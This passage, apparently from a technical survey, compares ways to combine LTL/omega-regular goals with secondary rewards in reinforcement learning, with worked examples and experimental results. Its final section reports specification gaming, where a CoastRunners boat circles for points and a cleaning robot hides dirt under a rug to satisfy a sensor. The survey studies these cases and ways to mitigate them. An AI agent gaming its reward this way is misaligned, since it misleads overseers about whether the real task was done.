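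That limit can be very loose. With ten states, two actions, deadlines of at most 100 steps and 90% confidence, the regret bound that Majumdar and colleagues prove for reaching a goal safely falls below K, the number of episodes, only after about 300 million episodes. Regret can never exceed 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until then. In their grid-world experiment, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the one by Perez and colleagues.

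## When the frequency of success should also count

Suppose one robot is at a gate every two seconds and another is there once every million seconds, or about every eleven and a half days. If both continue forever, both satisfy GF gate with probability 1, so the goal gives no reason to prefer the first. Under GF gate, it also makes no difference how much energy each visit uses or whether the robot spends its first hundred years at the dock. Anyone who buys a robot to look after a gate will care about visit frequency, energy use and the initial delay.

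A natural approach is to compare policies by satisfaction probability first and use frequency to choose among the best of them. If the patrol robot takes the bridge, patrolling and guarding are equally likely to satisfy GF gate, but guarding has a higher average frequency of visits, so the robot should guard. Crossing by the ford and then guarding also has a higher average than patrolling, but its lower satisfaction probability rules it out.

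The second criterion can also be something other than frequency, such as the order of events. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to bring both mail and coffee to an office, and should preferably fetch the mail first so that the coffee does not get cold. An omega-regular goal can require both deliveries, and a reward can express the preference for fetching the mail first.

### Satisfaction first, discounted reward second

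The omega-regular reward machine, which Hahn and colleagues introduced with the example of the office robot and the dangling wire, encodes this order of priority in a Büchi automaton whose transitions also carry rewards. The objective is to maximize discounted reward among the policies most likely to take accepting transitions infinitely often.

There may be no best policy for this objective. Suppose an agent chooses *a* or *b* at each step, earns 1 for every *a*, and has to choose *b* infinitely often. Always choosing *a* earns a discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ) but fails the goal. The agent meets the goal if it chooses *a* for a long time and then *b* forever, and delaying the switch brings its reward as close to 1/(1 − γ) as we like without reaching it. We can therefore only guarantee a policy that is nearly optimal in reward.

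If the designer knows the MDP, two linear programs are enough. The first finds the highest probability of satisfying the goal from each state, and the designer deletes every action that would lower it. The second finds the policy with the highest discounted reward among the remaining actions. That policy may still fail the goal, as always choosing *a* does, so the agent follows it until later rewards hardly matter and then switches to a policy that meets the goal.

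For learning, Hahn and colleagues split each run into two phases. In the first phase the agent earns the ordinary rewards without a discount, but after each step the phase ends with probability 1 − γ. The reward at step n then arrives with probability γⁿ⁻¹, which gives the same expected total as discounting. (The formal definition swaps the probabilities of staying in the phase and leaving it, but the caption to the diagram has them the right way round.) In the second phase only the goal counts. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, as in the scheme with fading weights, and the agent then receives a prize f. With ζ close to 1, a policy's best total is about

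discounted reward + f × satisfaction probability.

A large enough f gives the goal strict priority. Roughly, f has to exceed the largest possible difference in discounted reward divided by the gap between the two highest distinct satisfaction probabilities. The designer of a learning agent does not know that gap.

They tested the method with Q-learning on nine problems whose products had between 6 and 1,254 states. Learning took between 0.3 and 165 seconds, and the learned values matched those from the linear programs in every case. The office patrol, where the robot learned to take the long way round and avoid the wire, was the slowest.

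### Certain success as a condition

*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter condition, under which the agent maximises discounted reward using only policies that meet the goal with probability 1. The patrol robot would have no admissible policy, since its highest probability of meeting the goal is 0.9.

Here too, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can repeat a two-step loop that earns 1 per lap, or leave for a goal state where it stays and earns nothing. At γ = 0.9, looping forever is worth 4.74 but never reaches the goal. Leaving after ten laps is worth 4.16 and after twenty laps 4.67, and each extra lap adds a little more. A deterministic memoryless policy that reaches the goal has to leave at once, so it earns nothing. A randomized memoryless policy that leaves with probability 0.01 at each opportunity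 is certain to reach the goal eventually and is worth 4.50.

Zeitler and colleagues prove that both kinds of remedy work in general. For every ε above 0, some deterministic policy with finite memory and some randomised memoryless policy meet the goal with probability 1 and come within ε of the highest reward. If the MDP is known, an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time, or report that no policy meets the goal with probability 1. The deterministic policy pursues reward for a fixed number of steps, using only actions after which the goal can still be met with probability 1, and then pursues the goal. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, pursuing reward for 688 steps is enough.

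In their main experiments, an aircraft follows a leader and chooses between two controllers at each step. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it uses the experimental controller, which would lead it to break the constraint if used alone. In the hardest version, two aircraft must both keep returning to a target region without getting too close to each other. Once both have visited the region, the episode ends in success with some probability; otherwise, both must visit it again. The training reward therefore works much like the lottery with ζ.

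| Training method for the two aircraft | Share of the maximum reward | Episodes that met the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation, safety penalty only | 99% | 0% |
| Proximal policy optimisation, penalties for safety and the goal | 59% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic, penalties for safety and the goal | 100% | 0% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 23% | 12% |

All of these are standard deep-learning methods. Only proximal policy optimisation with both penalties met the goal in this version as well as in the two easier ones, which have a single aircraft. Soft actor-critic with both penalties met it only in the easier two. A finite episode cannot confirm that the visits would go on for ever, and the theorem does not cover a neural network's approximations, so the 100% is evidence only about the episodes. Even so, the table shows that meeting the goal can reduce the reward, by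 about 40% in the version with two aircraft.

### The best average among successful policies

Discounting makes the second criterion depend mostly on early steps, so Kazemi and colleagues use average reward for it instead. They do this for absolute liveness goals in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, the same conditions as in their translation without restarts. In such environments the highest satisfaction probability is 0 or 1, so no policy gives up a little probability for a lot of reward, though the two criteria can still favor different policies.

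In one example, an agent moves between two places, A and B. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays at B, and it has to visit A infinitely often. If it repeatedly stays at B for k steps, visits A and comes back, its average reward per step is k/(k + 2), because the two moves earn nothing. With k = 198, the average is 0.99. No policy with finite memory can visit A infinitely often and average exactly 1, but an agent that increases k every round does both.

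Their reward machine produces this behaviour with one extra bit. While the bit is 0, the agent earns the external reward. At each step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β, and the agent is then penalised at every step until it takes an accepting transition, which sets the bit back to 0. The agent can also reset the bit or the goal's automaton, but this incurs a large reset penalty. Kazemi and colleagues prove that if β is small enough, and the reset penalty is then large enough for that β, every deterministic memoryless policy with the best average reward on the product satisfies the goal with the highest probability and comes within ε of the best external average. Letting β shrink towards zero during the run removes the ε but requires infinite memory.

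In all seven of their test problems, Differential Q-learning found a policy that met the goal with probability 1. The average was 0.999 on the example with two places, where 1 is optimal, and between −0.1 and 0.004 on the others, where 0 is optimal. (With β fixed at the default of 0.05, the agent would stay at B for about 20 steps per round and average about 0.91, so the figure of 0.999 presumably comes from the version in which β shrinks.)

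An agent that visits A at ever longer intervals still meets the goal, but its visits become too rare to be useful. The discounted objectives have a similar effect, since a nearly optimal agent collects its reward first and turns to the goal later. Putting satisfaction first protects the goal, but not how often or how soon the agent visits A. A designer who wants frequent visits has to attach the secondary reward to them. The patrol robot would stay at the gate if it earned a reward for each step there, but would visit less and less often if it earned the reward for each step of charging.

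### A large gain in frequency for a tiny risk

Strict priority can also sacrifice a lot of reward when the reward does count visits. Suppose a courier robot must make deliveries forever and can choose between two routes. The slow route never fails and allows a delivery every 1,000 steps. The fast route allows one every two steps, but there is a 0.0001 chance that the robot breaks down on the first step and never delivers anything.

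| Route | Probability of delivering for ever | Expected deliveries in a million steps | Discounted deliveries at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| Fast | 0.9999 | 499,950 | 49.7 |

Under strict priority, the robot takes the slow route. It gives up 99.8% of the expected deliveries to remove a risk of one in ten thousand.

Whether the slow route is the better choice depends on what a breakdown means. If a broken-down robot could block the only way out of a mine, the slow route may well be right. If someone can fetch the robot and send out another, the slow route is absurd, but the model is also wrong, because breakdowns in it are permanent. Once the model includes the replacement, both routes succeed with probability 1, and the fast one is preferable because it succeeds more often.

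The choice is also very sensitive to small errors in the model. Strict priority would select the fast route if it had no risk, but selects the slow one if the fast route has any risk. A designer who tried the fast route 10,000 times would still have a 37% chance of seeing no breakdown. Now suppose, more realistically than in the original model, that on both routes the robot has an additional one-in-a-billion chance of breaking down for good at every step. Every policy then eventually fails with probability 1, so both routes have a satisfaction probability of 0 and frequency again decides between them.

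A designer could instead give failure a finite penalty by adding the two quantities with a weight. The prize f has this effect when it is too small to give strict priority. The courier takes the slow route only if f is above about 497,000. Hahn and colleagues used values from 10 to 500 in their experiments, and at those values the courier would take the fast route.

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, maximise a weighted sum openly. Their agent maximises R + wV, where R is the ordinary discounted reward, V is the goal's value under eventual discounting and w is the weight. They prove that the goal has strict priority if

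w > (highest reward − lowest reward) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where ε is the gap between the highest V and the highest V of any policy that falls short of it. For the courier, with both discount factors at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the two routes differ in V by 0.0099, so the bound is about 10,100. A direct calculation gives about 5,025. If the agent may randomise, there is strictly speaking no gap, since it could take the fast route with any tiny probability. The weight still works here because the score of such a mixture lies between the scores of the two routes.

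In practice ε is unknown, so Shah and colleagues let the user set w to trade off the goal against the reward. They also found that the right weight is not enough for learning. In one test, an agent had to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one, and it could collect extra reward in some small purple regions. It learned to collect the extra reward and ignored the goal, which gave reward only after the agent had visited all three colours. Rewarding progress through the automaton's cycles corrected this, and it produced better policies than earlier ways of shaping the reward across three domains with continuous movement.

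### A minimum probability instead of the maximum

Another way to soften strict priority is to require the satisfaction probability to meet a threshold instead of maximizing it. If the threshold is 0.999, the courier can take the fast route. If it is 0.99995, the courier can choose the route by tossing a fair coin at the start, which meets the threshold exactly and still yields about 250,000 expected deliveries in a million steps.

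*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies thresholds of this kind, but for two repeated-reachability goals and without a reward for frequency. The objective is to maximise the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often while keeping the probability of visiting another set infinitely often at or above q. For example, a robot might maximise the probability that it keeps servicing a set of sites for ever, while keeping the probability that it always returns to its charger at or above a minimum.

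The threshold changes what kind of policy the agent needs. In one example, the agent can stay where it is or leave, and leaving is equally likely to end in a good state or a bad one. Its goal is to reach the good state, but it has to avoid the bad one with probability at least 0.9, so it should leave with a total probability of 0.2. A memoryless policy cannot achieve this, because any chance of leaving at each step means the agent eventually leaves with probability 1. The agent instead has to choose at random once, at the start, and keep to that choice. In another example, the agent has to alternate between two places forever, which a deterministic memoryless policy cannot do either. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever the constraint can be met, it is enough to choose at random between two memoryless policies at the start, provided that those policies can also randomise. If they must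 be deterministic, the agent needs one extra bit of memory.

Their learning algorithm can sample any state and action on demand. It uses the samples to work out the largest end components, merges each into a single state with an added action for staying there for ever, and solves the resulting problem with an existing method for average reward under a constraint. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs for each state and action is

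1/p + B/ε².

Here p is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities inside the end components, B bounds the expected time before the agent settles, and ε is the permitted error. With high probability, the policy it returns falls short of both the best value and the threshold by at most ε.

The work is theoretical, but a lower bound shows that the algorithm is close to optimal. In the proof, one action succeeds with probability 1/2, and another leads to a state from which the agent can keep reaching a good state only if one transition has a positive probability. If that probability is p, the agent needs about 1/p samples to detect the transition. An agent that maximises average reward loses little by missing it, because very rare good states add almost nothing to the average. For repeated reachability, the same transition raises the highest achievable probability of success from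 1/2 to 1.

### Urgency as part of the goal

All of these methods keep the original goal and add to it. Discounted LTL, which Alur and colleagues translate into reward machines, changes the goal itself so that promptness counts. Each run gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of simply meeting or failing a formula. If *good* first holds at step n, counting from 0, then F good has the value λⁿ, where λ is the formula's discount factor. If *good* first fails at step n, then G good has the value 1 − λⁿ.

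For GF good, the value of a run depends on the gaps between good steps. A gap that starts at step n and lasts m steps has weight λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and the value is 1 minus the largest weight. Long gaps therefore lower the value more than short ones, and early gaps more than late ones.

| Run | Does it satisfy GF good in LTL? | Value in discounted LTL at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Good at every second step | yes | 0.99 |
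| Good at every 10th step | yes | 0.91 |
| Good at every 100th step | yes | 0.37 |
| Good at every 1,000th step | yes | 0.00004 |
| Good for the first 1,000 steps, then never again | no | 0.99996 |

In the standard example, the safe policy scores 0.91 and the risky one 0.5, so discounted LTL ranks them correctly, but the order reverses once the ring has 70 or more states. The last row of the table shows a bigger departure from LTL, since a run that fails permanently after 1,000 steps scores higher than one that succeeds every second step forever. FG good has a similar value, the largest λⁿ(1 − λᵐ) over all stretches of good steps, so a long good stretch near the start scores almost as well as settling permanently. Discounted LTL also gives positive values to contradictions. No run satisfies both G good and F ¬good in LTL, but in discounted LTL a run that is good for 69 steps and then bad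 scores about 0.5 for their conjunction.

Discounting makes the objective learnable. At λ = 0.99, nothing that happens after 459 steps can change a value by more than 0.01, so a tiny probability of leaving a state hardly matters. Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for discounted LTL without knowledge of the transition probabilities. Their construction remembers every label seen up to the cut-off, which would be impractical for 459 steps, and they report no experiments. When the discount factors are equal, the translation into a reward machine works and the best policy needs only finite memory. When they differ, the best policy can require infinite memory, because the best time to move on may depend on exactly how long the agent has already waited.

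Fu, Han and Topcu (2015), in *Optimal control in Markov decision processes via distributed optimization*, go further and make frequency the goal itself. They give a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and maximise the average. This measure goes wrong in the standard example, but here it matches what the designer wants, which is frequent visits. They apply it only to ergodic MDPs, where no mistake can permanently lower the average, so a memoryless policy with the best average also meets the repeated-reachability goal whenever that is possible.

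They compute the policy with a linear program whose variables are the long-run shares of time the agent spends on each action in each state. The shares must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. In their test, a robot on a grid of 50 by 50 cells had to keep visiting region 1 and then region 2, and also keep visiting region 3 and then region 4. The average converged too slowly, so they maximised discounted reward at γ = 0.98 and multiplied the result, 0.9998, by 1 − γ. This gave 0.02, or one accepting visit every 50 steps. The estimate is weak evidence about the long run, since a single immediate visit followed by none would also have given 0.02.

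### Wrong events and wrong sums

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The designer of this reward assumed that players would also want to finish the race, but an agent trained to earn points went after targets instead of finishing. Hahn and colleagues use the boat as an example of specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies a specification literally but not as its designer intended. They suggest an omega-regular reward machine that requires the boat to finish eventually and gives the discounted target reward second priority.

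With this objective the boat would finish, but perhaps not soon. Its choice resembles the two-step loop of Zeitler and colleagues. Suppose the boat can collect targets at a steady rate and finishing ends the rewards. If it leaves for the finish after k steps, it has collected a share 1 − γᵏ of the maximum discounted reward. At γ = 0.99 it has to circle for at least 459 steps to come within 1% of that maximum, and another lap always adds a little more. For a race it would be better to reward the finish itself and discount that reward. Discounting makes a slow success worth less than a quick one, which is wrong for plain reachability but is what the designer of a race wants.

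Hahn and colleagues present the boat and the office robot as reasons to go beyond ordinary reward machines, but the two have different faults. The office robot earns a reward each time it completes a round, which is what its designer wants it to do. The mistake is adding up the rewards, which lets faster rounds make up for a risk of permanent failure. The boat is rewarded for the wrong event, because hitting a target is not progress towards the finish.

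To tell the faults apart, a designer can ask whether an agent that makes the rewarded event happen infinitely often with certainty would be satisfactory. It would be for the office robot, but not for the circling boat. The boat already hits targets infinitely often, so every scheme that correctly translates that goal would give it a perfect score. Eventual discounting, commitment rewards and strict priority all fix how rewards are added up, but they can't correct a poor choice of which event to reward.

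In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small environment that deliberately rewards the wrong event. A robot on a grid of 25 cells should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells where no dirt is visible. The robot can also hide dirt under a rug. After 500 training episodes, it reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 but had delivered no dirt to the bin.

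Osei then penalized the robot for each piece of dirt it covered and each piece it was still carrying at the end. Dirt the sensor can no longer detect must be in the bin, under a rug or held by the robot, so the gain in sensor score equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalties. The penalty therefore measures the gap between the sensor and the real task exactly, but only because Osei already knew every way to raise the score without delivering dirt. The retrained robot, which also learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning, had the same sensor score of 23 and covered nothing. It delivered two of the four pieces and finished the episode still holding a third.
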